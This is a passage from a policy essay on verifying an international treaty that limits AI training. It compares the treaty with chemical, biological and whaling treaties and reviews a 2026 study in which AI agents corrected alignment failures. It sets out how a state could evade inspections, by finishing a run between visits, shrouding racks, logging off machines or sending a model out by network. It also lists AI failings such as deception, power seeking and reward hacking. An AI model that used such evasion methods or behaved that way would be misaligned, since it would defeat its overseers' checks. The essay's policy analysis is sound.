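| People leaving the site | Inspectors may not search staff or their private cars | Officials from a party may inspect people and vehicles |
| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General chooses the team | Accuser and accused must both approve the team |
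| Limit per year | None | 20 in each party's territory |

Under Article X(3), any party may request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. If the United States asks to inspect a Chinese site, China can block the request by withholding consent. China could likewise protect a site in a friendly country. The two governments can agree to inspect any other country, and each state that later joins the Council will gain the same protection.

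The consensus rule undermines the draft's other improvements. Access within 24 hours is much faster than in the chemical convention, but the 24 hours begin only when the Council decides, so an accused member could delay access for weeks by delaying its consent. If the accuser first uses the draft's dispute procedure, the accused has five days to explain itself, which brings the minimum to six days.

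The right to approve inspectors could also cause delay. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable people in advance, but the draft has no remedy if the accused state then rejects everyone available. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states object to named inspectors beforehand, but not once they have notice of an inspection. The cap of 20 a year matters mainly to states outside the Council, since Council members can already refuse every request. Raising the cap also needs consensus.

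The notes call challenge inspections critical because, without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear that the other is cheating. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets each of the two countries best able to build superintelligence block inspections of itself. The notes do not defend the rule directly. They argue more generally that the institutions should reflect where power lies, and that Washington and Beijing will rely mostly on their own intelligence anyway.

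A government that vetoed an inspection would look guilty, and its accuser could still act under Article XII without the Council's permission. That threat might persuade the accused government to admit inspectors, which is another defence of the veto. But a veto would block inspection, the milder remedy, and leave force, which may not be a credible threat between two nuclear powers.

Scher's later paper on verification describes an alternative, an international search warrant approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has consented to. The host would then consent once, before any accusation, instead of each time. The draft's annual cap could also become an entitlement to 20 inspections that no host may refuse.

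Withdrawal would be much harder than staying in with a protected site. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It remains exposed to Article XII afterwards. The harder it is to leave, the more reason a doubtful government has to seek exemptions within the agreement. Finke suggests four months' notice, which would be shorter than the period in most of the 86 international agreements that an earlier study compared.

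### Twenty-eight hours at an exempt site

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using an eight-bit number format at half their rated speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 731 days, about two years, to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. An unmonitored site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 625 times that capacity, so at the same efficiency it would reach the limit in about 28 hours.

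This estimate assumes that nobody monitors the site, that its cables are fast enough for training, and that the team has its code and data ready. It also assumes that 10,000 chips work together as efficiently as 16, which is optimistic because large clusters lose time to communication and breakdowns. At half that efficiency, the run would take 56 hours.

In the 108 hours that the chemical convention allows before access, the site could complete almost four runs at the limit, or a single run of about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, a prominent reasoning model of early 2025, is only slightly higher. Any exempt site with more than about 2,600 H100-equivalents could finish one run at the limit in that time.

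The draft's 24-hour deadline suits the problem much better. A site that started training only when the Council called the inspection would need about 11,700 H100-equivalents to reach 10^24 FLOP in time. But the 10,000-chip site could reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model in less than three hours.

These comparisons show that a prohibited run could start and finish between two inspections. A nerve-agent plant takes far longer to build and operate, so occasional inspections have a reasonable chance of catching it. The comparisons do not predict what inspectors would interrupt, because a state intent on cheating would not wait for an accusation before starting.

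### Shrouds and logged-off computers

Inspectors who arrived after such a run would need evidence of what the chips had done. Article X requires them to take "absolute care" of the host's sensitive information, but it doesn't list what the host may cover or switch off. Negotiators might well borrow the list in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets hosts shroud sensitive equipment and log off computers.

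Shrouding equipment, logging off computers and turning off the power usually do little harm to an inspection of a chemical plant, because a wipe sample taken beside a shrouded reactor can still reveal nerve agent. A training run leaves no such residue. The same racks, cables and cooling can serve a weather forecast, a chatbot or a banned experiment, so inspectors would have to tell them apart by the program, the contents of memory and the traffic between chips. Logging off hides the program, and turning off the power erases the working memory. A shroud over the racks conceals the main physical clues, the number of chips and the speed of the cables joining them. A host could do all this for sincere military reasons, and the inspectors would leave knowing only that the building was a data centre.

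The resulting model is also easy to remove. The draft's power to search people and vehicles would make it harder to carry a model out on a portable drive, but Article X does not mention data connections. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. An ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second link could send it elsewhere in under three minutes.

The rules for a data centre would therefore have to reverse some of the rules for chemical inspections. Once notified, the host would have to keep the machines running, preserve their records, leave the cables visible and close the outside connections while inspectors watched. Even closing the connections might be unacceptable for a working military network.

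### Ways of checking secret computing

Article VII relies instead on gathering evidence continuously, so that less depends on what inspectors find when they arrive. Its least intrusive methods measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more communication between chips than inference does, so sensors might distinguish the two without reading any data. The technical body could also limit the speed of the connections, which would make large-scale training impractical but still allow inference. The host would reveal how busy its computers were, but not what they were computing. Their activity could perhaps still show when a military operation had begun.

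Power meters and network sensors are ordinary equipment, but interpreting their readings is harder. Scher cites work on classifying computing jobs by power draw and memory use, but adds that most realistic definitions of restricted research would not match these categories neatly. A model writing training code is doing inference, which is possible even over slow network connections. In the notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much in this way. But by June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

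The operator can also declare each job, and the technical body can rerun some of them on other machines to check that the results match. Suppose a ministry disguises the 28-hour run as 28 one-hour jobs with false descriptions, scattered through a year's work. If inspectors rerun a random 1% of the year's hours, they have about a 25% chance of selecting at least one of the false jobs. Rerunning 10% raises the chance to about 95% but requires roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents working all year. The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false description.

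AI calculations do not always repeat exactly, because rounding errors vary with the order in which chips add numbers. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Rerunning a calculation also reveals more than the other methods, since whoever does it needs the program and its inputs, and at an intelligence agency the inputs might be intercepted messages. Tools for proving which data went into a model could support such checks, but Scher thinks they need more research before anyone can deploy them.

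Inspectors might be able to check classified work without seeing it by using a mutually verified data centre, a small computing site that both governments have examined and neither controls alone. Each side could choose some of the hardware at random and take it apart to look for tampering. The host would then bring encrypted copies of the sampled jobs, an agreed program would rerun them, and only a result such as "all jobs matched" would leave the building. Afterwards the two sides would destroy the storage together.

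Such an answer would reveal almost nothing about the jobs, but its value would depend on whether they were really run at the site. The host could supply records of innocent work while its chips did something else, and the centre would then confirm a false account. To prevent this, sensors or attested logs at the classified site would have to tie the records to the chips. No such centre is publicly known to exist in 2026, and the draft does not provide for one, though it lets the technical body evaluate models in its own facilities.

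The logs are another obstacle, because Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. Drawing on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues, they expect adequate mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, and somewhat longer to put into chips.

Employee attestations need no new technology. In Scher's version, at least five people from different divisions of an organisation would periodically sign a statement that no restricted research was under way or planned. This follows the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports and punishes false statements. The attestations would disclose no secrets and cost little, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary. At a classified site, the government could choose the signatories and divide the work so that they signed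 in good faith without knowing what their colleagues were doing.

An attestation would carry more weight if employees could safely contradict it. Article X voids contract terms that forbid reporting a violation, prohibits criminal action against people who report one in good faith, and obliges parties to offer them asylum. It makes no exception for classified work, so the treaty would protect an air force programmer who told the coalition about a banned experiment. According to Scher, whistleblower channels, interviews and attestations could start almost immediately, whereas verifying what chips are doing still needs significant research. The methods that are ready in 2026 therefore depend on people whom the suspected government may control.

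### Flexible treatment and fairness

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for varying the checks. First, a data centre where frontier models were once trained could contribute far more to a forbidden training run than a bank's computers, so it may need closer monitoring. Second, less intrusive rules for sensitive sites would make the agreement easier to accept. Scher and colleagues assume in the notes that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security interests. These states might not sign if every signals-intelligence centre had to admit foreign inspectors on the same terms as a commercial data centre.

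The notes also acknowledge that different protocols could damage the agreement if parties see them as unfair. States with no secret data centres would probably be the first to complain. A university in Brazil with 20 H100s in one cluster, just above the limit, might have to move them to a declared site and connect to them remotely, while an American intelligence agency with 10,000 could negotiate how it is monitored. The nuclear treaty's comparable division between the five recognised weapon states and everyone else has caused resentment for decades.

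American and Chinese officials would be suspicious of each other's sensitive sites, because a government could most easily hide a forbidden project in a military compound. Equally light checks on both sides would not remove that suspicion. Varying the methods of checking while holding every site to the same standard of proof would help more. Article VII(3) already sets such a standard by requiring chips to stay off when the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance.

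To make that standard effective, drafters could bar Council members from voting on their own sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. The United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms. If they kept the veto, Article VII(5) could become a national-security exemption for them in practice, while another country's army that refused the same checks would have to switch off its computers.

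## Defensive and scientific research as permitted purposes

The draft superintelligence treaty would let officials approve large training runs for purposes they consider safe. Two older treaties let the government doing the work decide, at least at first, whether its purpose is permitted. The Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research on germs, and the whaling convention lets governments license the killing of whales for science. Critics have accused governments of stretching both permissions, and an international court ruled on the whaling complaint.

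### What the Biological Weapons Convention permits

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and Rissanen, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, calls it the foundation of international biological arms control. Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes masks and detectors. The article's second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in ...".

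Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not list specific germs, set quantities, or mention research. A state may therefore study a disease freely until the study becomes weapons development, but the convention does not define when that happens.

Suppose army scientists want to know whether their vaccine would protect soldiers against a germ sprayed by an enemy. They grow the germ, turn it into a fine mist, expose vaccinated animals to it and count the survivors. Army doctors learn from the results whether the vaccine works, but a planner of germ attacks could also learn from them how well the mist infects and whether the vaccine would stop it. The cultures, equipment and notebooks could be identical in a defensive and an offensive programme, and the quantities are small in either case.

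Specialists have tended to judge an experiment by the national programme it belongs to. This is circular, because outsiders infer the nature of the programme largely from its experiments, and it leaves room for suspicion. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme, later wrote that officials there had regarded the American renunciation of such weapons in 1969 as a sham.

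### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In The New York Times on 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three secret American projects. SIPRI linked such work to a growing American sense of threat.

The CIA worried that Soviet bomblets, small munitions that scatter germs, might be for sale abroad, and it had tried and failed to buy one. In a CIA project called Clear Vision, a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, built a copy from the Soviet design and tested how well it dispersed its contents. The copy had no fuse, and the testers used harmless material.

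In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency set up a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment anyone could buy. It wanted to know whether a terrorist group could do the same, and whether the plant would produce signs that an intelligence service could detect. The factory made harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax.

Jefferson, a Defense Intelligence Agency project, was still being planned when the story appeared. Russian scientists had reported making a genetically modified strain of anthrax that could overcome a vaccine, and the United States had asked for a sample but not received one. The agency proposed to make a small amount of the strain and test whether the vaccine given to American troops protected against it.

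Officials argued that all three projects were protective. Nobody can design a vaccine or detector against a weapon they do not understand, and Article I does not limit how realistic a defensive study may be. According to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*, Pentagon lawyers reviewed Jefferson and concluded that it complied with the convention.

Critics of Clear Vision pointed out that the exception for protective purposes appears in the paragraph on germs and toxins but not in the one on weapons and means of delivery. Some Clinton administration officials had argued on this basis that a copy of a germ bomb was a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA's side replied that a device without a fuse, built for study, was not a weapon. The dispute partly concerns the word "designed". It may refer to the object, which Soviet engineers had certainly designed for hostile use, or to the intention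 of whoever builds the copy, in which case a government can always claim a defensive purpose.

The other objection was that if Iran had secretly copied a Soviet germ bomb, built a germ factory and planned to make vaccine-resistant anthrax, the United States would almost certainly have cited the three projects together as proof of a weapons programme. The United States had not mentioned Clear Vision in the annual declarations that parties exchange to build confidence, according to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*. Elisa Harris, who had worked on biological weapons policy in Clinton's National Security Council, argued in The New York Times that such research should not be hidden.

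Of the three, Bacchus is the easiest to defend, since it used harmless bacteria and answered a question about detection. Clear Vision is the hardest, because its defenders need the more permissive reading of "designed". Jefferson had an obvious medical purpose, but it also meant creating a strain that the United States had good reason to fear. Secrecy weakened the case for all three, because other governments could not hear the defensive explanation before they heard the accusation.

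### The inspection protocol that Washington rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In September 1994, a special conference began an effort to negotiate a protocol that would add them. Dando and Whitby (2025) review that effort, in which they took part as members of civil society. By the spring of 2001, the chairman had produced a full draft. It would have required states to declare their main biological defence sites and certain other laboratories, and to accept visits to them. A state that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation, during which the host could have managed the investigators' access.

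On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said further changes to the text could not save it. The US government believed it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" while doing little to expose violators.

The defence worry was that a list of sites and projects would show an adversary which attacks the United States felt least able to withstand. Six weeks later The New York Times reported that officials had called the need to keep such projects secret a significant reason for the rejection. The protocol would probably have allowed visits to sites including Battelle's laboratory in Ohio, which the Pentagon had chosen for Jefferson.

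Drug and biotechnology companies feared that visitors would learn how they made their products. Unlike ordinary chemical manufacturers, they also faced the risk that a visitor could leave with a trace of a production microbe and grow more of it.

The United States also argued that visits would find little. A germ plant can be small, can make vaccines one month and weapons the next, and is easy to clean. Bacchus, a working germ factory built from ordinary purchases, supports this argument. But it also supports the case for the protocol, because when a building and its equipment reveal so little, outsiders depend heavily on a government's own account of its work and on the chance to question it. The protocol would have required such an account from every party.

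In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. More than two decades later, Dando and Whitby still thought rapid progress on the question was unlikely. The defensive exemption therefore has no numerical limit or outside review, and governments have no binding duty to report how they use it.

### Chemical research under a cap

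The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits protective research, but it limits how much of the most dangerous material a state may have. Schedule 1, the strictest of its three lists, covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, including the nerve agents sarin and VX. A complete ban would have blocked the medical uses of some of these chemicals, such as a nitrogen mustard that doctors have given to cancer patients.

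Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. In addition to its general purpose test, the convention limits a state to holding one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time and acquiring one tonne in a year. That is enough to test masks and detectors but far too little to equip an army. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined.

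The convention also limits where a state may make the chemicals.

| Place | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | All four | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

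The small-scale facility may not use equipment arranged for continuous production. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. These rules limit how quickly a state that decided to cheat could make a militarily useful amount there.

A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. It must then report each year what the facility made, how much it used and for what, and what it expects to make the next year. At the 10 kg sites, inspectors check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". A ministry that made 9 kg of nerve agent but could account for experiments needing only 1 kg would be under its cap but would still have to explain the other 8 kg.

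The 100 g rule for laboratories expressly excludes protective work, so a defence ministry cannot avoid declaration by dividing its mask tests among universities. It could, however, describe the work as basic research. Twenty laboratories making 99 g each would then produce almost 2 kg a year with no declaration. The only limit on the number of such laboratories is the national ceiling of one tonne, which it would take 10,000 laboratories making 100 g each to reach.

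Lists and caps need updating. The original rules required 30 days' notice before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical to another country, even a few milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic use. Within three years of the convention's start, the parties had dropped the advance notice for such transfers of up to 5 mg. A more serious gap lasted until June 2020, when Schedule 1 was extended to cover the Novichok family of nerve agents, two years after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Before then, the purpose test applied to these agents, but a state could have made them for protective research without counting them towards its one-tonne cap, keeping to the limit on sites or filing yearly reports.

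### Whaling by special permit

The whaling convention of 1946 created the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits. Article VIII lets any member government grant its nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever limits on numbers and other conditions the government "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the convention's other rules. The Commission's Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits, but these comments are not binding.

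In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero. Japan objected, which would have freed it from the ban, but it withdrew the objection in 1986 under US pressure. Its commercial hunt in the Antarctic ended after the 1986–87 season. The next season it began a research programme there called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Australia took Japan to court over it in 2010, and New Zealand intervened.

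JARPA II aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and to model how whale species compete for food. Its plan called for catching 850 minke whales a year, give or take 10%, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan caught 853 minke whales in the first season and fewer in every later season, including 505 in the second and 551 in the third. By 2012–13 the catch had fallen to 103, about 12% of the target. The programme took 18 fin whales in its first seven seasons and no humpbacks.

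The programme produced few scientific results. By the time of the case, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to two peer-reviewed papers. These used data from seven and two whales respectively, together 0.25% of those killed, and neither addressed the programme's stated objectives.

### The Court's test

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) depended on the meaning of "for purposes of scientific research". The Court accepted that a government may refuse a permit or choose its conditions, but held that whether the killing of whales is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It then considered separately whether the whaling programme involved scientific research and whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research.

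The Court first considered whether JARPA II involved scientific research. Australia proposed four criteria, including a defined question and peer review. The Court declined to adopt them, or any general definition, and found that the programme's systematic collection and analysis of data could broadly count as scientific research.

The Court then considered whether the killing was "for purposes of" that science by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It examined the decision to use lethal methods, the number of whales and how Japan had chosen it, the gap between planned and actual catches, the timetable, the scientific output and cooperation with other researchers. It expected Japan, as the state that had issued the permits, to explain its reasons. It did not ask whether the objectives were important or whether the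 design was the best available.

Much of the case concerned the figure of 850 whales. The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change it is meant to detect, and how soon. In a simple comparison of averages, detecting a change half as large requires four times as many animals. Measuring a steady trend with the same precision in six years instead of twelve takes about eight times as many animals a year, assuming equal samples every year. Researchers can therefore justify almost any sample size by adjusting these choices.

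Japan used a six-year research period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for the other species. Its expert, Lars Walløe, called the six-year period arbitrary, and Japan changed its explanation for it during the hearings. The plan seldom explained why it aimed to detect one rate of change and not another, yet these choices repeatedly produced a sample size of roughly 850 whales. The Court thought this lent support to Australia's claim that Japan had started with the sample size and worked backwards.

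The low catches further damaged Japan's case. Japan maintained that the smaller samples were still useful, since it could extend the study or accept less precise results. The Court reasoned that, if this was true, it was doubtful that the programme had needed 850 whales a year. Japan had also left its targets unchanged for years while catching no humpbacks, although its plan to model competition among three whale species supposedly depended on killing all of them.

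The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods, such as taking small skin samples. A 2007 Japanese paper had described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. The convention allows the sale of meat from research whaling, and the Court did not treat the sales alone as proof of a commercial purpose. But a government may not fund its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably requires. Officials may have other motives, provided the scientific objectives alone justify the programme's scale.

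The Court held by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits for JARPA II fell outside Article VIII, so the ban on commercial whaling applied. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and to issue no more for the programme.

### Japan's defence and the dissents

Japan's defence was more substantial than its publication record suggests. The official reason for the 1982 ban was that data on whale stocks were inadequate, so a country that wanted the ban lifted had reason to collect data. Examining stomachs and other internal organs requires dead whales, as both sides agreed. Japan's ships followed planned routes, even through areas with few whales, and took animals at random from each group, which a commercial fleet looking for the largest whales would not do. Japan blamed the low catches on a fire aboard its factory ship and on sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The Court thought sabotage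 might explain part of the shortfall in some seasons, but observed that catches had dropped before the incidents Japan described.

Japan also argued that judges cannot settle disputes over scientific policy. Late in the hearings it accepted that a government's decision must be "objectively reasonable", but it thought the judges should ask only whether a state could reasonably regard the programme as science. This was a more lenient test than the one the Court applied.

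Judge Owada (2014), dissenting in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, thought the majority had taken over the Scientific Committee's role. He would have presumed that Japan acted in good faith and required Australia to prove otherwise with conclusive evidence. The treaty's history gives him some support, since the 1946 conference did not adopt a delegate's suggestion that governments consult the Commission before issuing permits. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Yusuf objected that the majority had called JARPA II scientific research and then found that its permits were not for scientific research, even though the programme was not commercial.

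As Yusuf's objection shows, the judgment oddly never decides what the surplus whales were for. The distinction is still workable. If a study needs 100 samples and the people running it take 850, the study is genuine and the other 750 samples have some other purpose, which a court need not identify. Owada's point about competence is harder to answer. The majority avoided choosing between rival scientific theories by examining whether Japan's own reasons supported its sample sizes, but a government with better statisticians could pass that test more easily than an honest government with poor ones.

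Many scientists welcomed the approach. *The ICJ Whaling Case*, a 2017 law article, reports that a group writing in *Science* called it a model for separating scientific questions from other agendas in complicated disputes.

### What Japan did next

Japan said it would comply with the ruling, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014), and it killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. But the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling within the convention's terms, as Payne pointed out in *Australia v. Japan* (2014).

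In November 2014 Japan proposed a new Antarctic programme with a fixed term of 12 years and a catch of 333 minke whales a year, about 60% below the old target. The proposal answered several of the Court's criticisms. The Commission's expert review panel found that Japan had not shown a need to kill the whales, and the Scientific Committee then could not agree on the question. Japan started the programme anyway in December 2015 and took 333 whales that season.

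Two months earlier, Japan had changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on the living resources of the sea, so Australia could no longer bring a second case by the same route. No court decided whether 333 whales were proportionate to the new aims.

In September 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to bring back limited commercial whaling. Japan announced in December that it would leave the convention. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and it resumed commercial whaling the next day. By leaving, Japan gave up Article VIII, which had been the legal basis for its research hunts on the high seas, and it has since whaled only in its own waters.

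The Court's test partly succeeded. Judicial scrutiny cut the planned catch by more than half, and whaling under cover of research eventually ended. But Japan kept killing whales for four more Antarctic seasons after losing, and it could leave the treaty and avoid the Court's jurisdiction by giving notice.

### Caps, prior review and proportion

To permit defence research under an AI agreement, drafters could combine the chemical convention's caps with the whaling judgment's test of scale and add a review before the work begins.

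Suppose a defence ministry wants AI systems to run experiments on protecting its networks from automated attack. It registers this aim and a plan for 500 experiments of 10^20 FLOP each, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, but asks for an allowance of 10^25. The ministry would have to explain why it needs 200 times what its plan requires and show that it had considered asking for less. If it reported after a year that 10^22 FLOP had produced all the results it needed, its next request would have to start from that figure, just as Japan's satisfaction with smaller catches counted against its target of 850 whales.

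A cap would stop the ministry from winning every such argument by rewriting its aims. As in the chemical convention, the cap could apply to the whole country as well as to each site, because a limit that applies only to each site grows with the number of sites. If an agreement exempted every cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents, 1,000 exempt clusters could together hold 16,000 H100-equivalents.

Tests of proportion and caps on quantity both deal poorly with research that is dangerous in small amounts. Project Jefferson would have passed a test of proportion, because its vaccine trial required only a little of one modified anthrax strain, and no plausible cap would have excluded so small a quantity. A small experiment that found a much better way to train AI models would also pass both. For such work, the parties need to review the research question before the experiment is run.

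Reviewers of research claimed as scientific need the power to refuse it. When Japan submitted its plan for the JARPA II whaling programme to the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee, 63 of the committee's participants declined to take part because they had not finished reviewing the first programme. Japan issued the permits anyway, and the International Court of Justice still found, by thirteen votes to three, that it had met its duty to submit the plan for review. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring the reviewers' approval, with a deadline so that they could not block work by doing nothing.

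Secret defence projects would be the hardest to review, since a ministry may consider even a project's aim secret. The ministry could describe the aim to a few cleared reviewers from both sides and leave out the technical details. If it would not, the reviewers could not judge whether the scale of the work fit its purpose, and they would have good reason to refuse permission.

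## Safety research as a permitted purpose

Governments want exemptions for defence work mainly for their own benefit, whereas almost everyone who wants to slow AI would let safety research continue. A slowdown does little good unless somebody uses the extra time to learn how to make stronger systems safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of capable agents. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

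Scher and colleagues want a much longer halt, potentially lasting decades. Their draft treaty would still permit much safety work, because it restricts only research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the board of a single project to build highly capable AI set limits on the authority of AI systems and plan how to use automated research for safety as well as capability.

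The simplest proposals leave no room for safety experiments. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several options for the US government. In the simplest, companies could use their chips only to serve existing models to outside customers, and any other chips would sit idle. The group would like to reserve some computing for safety research even under this option, but it expects difficulty distinguishing that research from other work.

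### What counts as safety research

Safety research has no settled definition, but the term usually covers four kinds of work. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers. Alignment training changes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding honest replies. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, often with another model that reads its output and raises an alarm.

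All four kinds of research can help someone who only wants a stronger model. A good test of a skill also gives developers a target to train towards. Interpretability has already influenced the design of new models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and later that year a Stanford-led group used a test based on them to design H3, a new type of language model. Monitoring probably helps least, though a company with good monitors can safely give its agents more freedom.

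Alignment training is the kind of safety research that overlaps most with capabilities research, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on human judgement. People compare two samples of the system's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and the system is trained to produce behaviour that this model rates highly. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT, which it released that November, and a commercial race followed.

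A reviewer in 2017 could not have classified research on training language models with human feedback by its purpose. Many of the researchers cared about safety, and the work did make models more obedient and less offensive, but it also turned an awkward text predictor into a product. A limit on computing would not have restricted it either. OpenAI's figures imply that human-feedback training of the largest GPT-3 model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under 2% of the computing used to train the original model and half the amount at which the draft superintelligence treaty would require approval.

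### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined the results of dozens of models on general tests into one capability score and compared it with their scores on safety tests. Scores for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics were strongly correlated with capability, while scores for social bias were weakly correlated. More capable models were more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons. A company could therefore present a better truthfulness score as progress on safety when it had merely built a stronger model. The paper proposed counting work as safety research only if its results can be separated from general capability, which is close to the rule a treaty would need to permit safety research.

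Their method has weaknesses as a legal test. When Stephanie Lin and colleagues introduced TruthfulQA, a widely used truthfulness test, in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The correlation between capability and truthfulness can therefore reverse within a few years as training methods change. Companies with the strongest models also tend to do the most safety training, and a correlation across models cannot show whether capability or safety training raised a score. Moreover, a model that tells the truth because it knows more is still more truthful. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, in which training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning.

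For permit decisions, it would be more useful to know how much someone can improve a model's behaviour without changing its general ability. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested roughly this in August 2026, using AI systems to do the research.

### The automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct one alignment failure at a time in small, publicly available models. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Another copy of Claude read the code and blocked any method that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used data from the tests. Each approved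 method was allowed about 30 minutes of training on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the retrained model and shared the result with all five agents, and the agent began again.

Three to five public tests measured each failing. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one test scored zero overall. The program also rejected methods that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

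The ten failings are in the table below. The last column is a judgement about overlap and not a finding of the study.

| Failing | Behaviour the tests penalise | Would correcting it help an AI that does research? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Yes, it would criticise ideas better |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | Little |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Yes, it could use outside sources more safely |
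| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for needless advantage | Little |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false | Somewhat, through honest reports |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source does not support | Yes |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group drive the content | Little |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Little |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing the task | Yes, strongly |
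| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Yes |

For all ten failings, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods the team took forward still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised that version's alignment score in simulated scenarios to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

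The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failings. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

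This comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from chance. The geometric mean must have penalised single attempts especially heavily, since one test without improvement reduced the score to zero. For three of the seven failings, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

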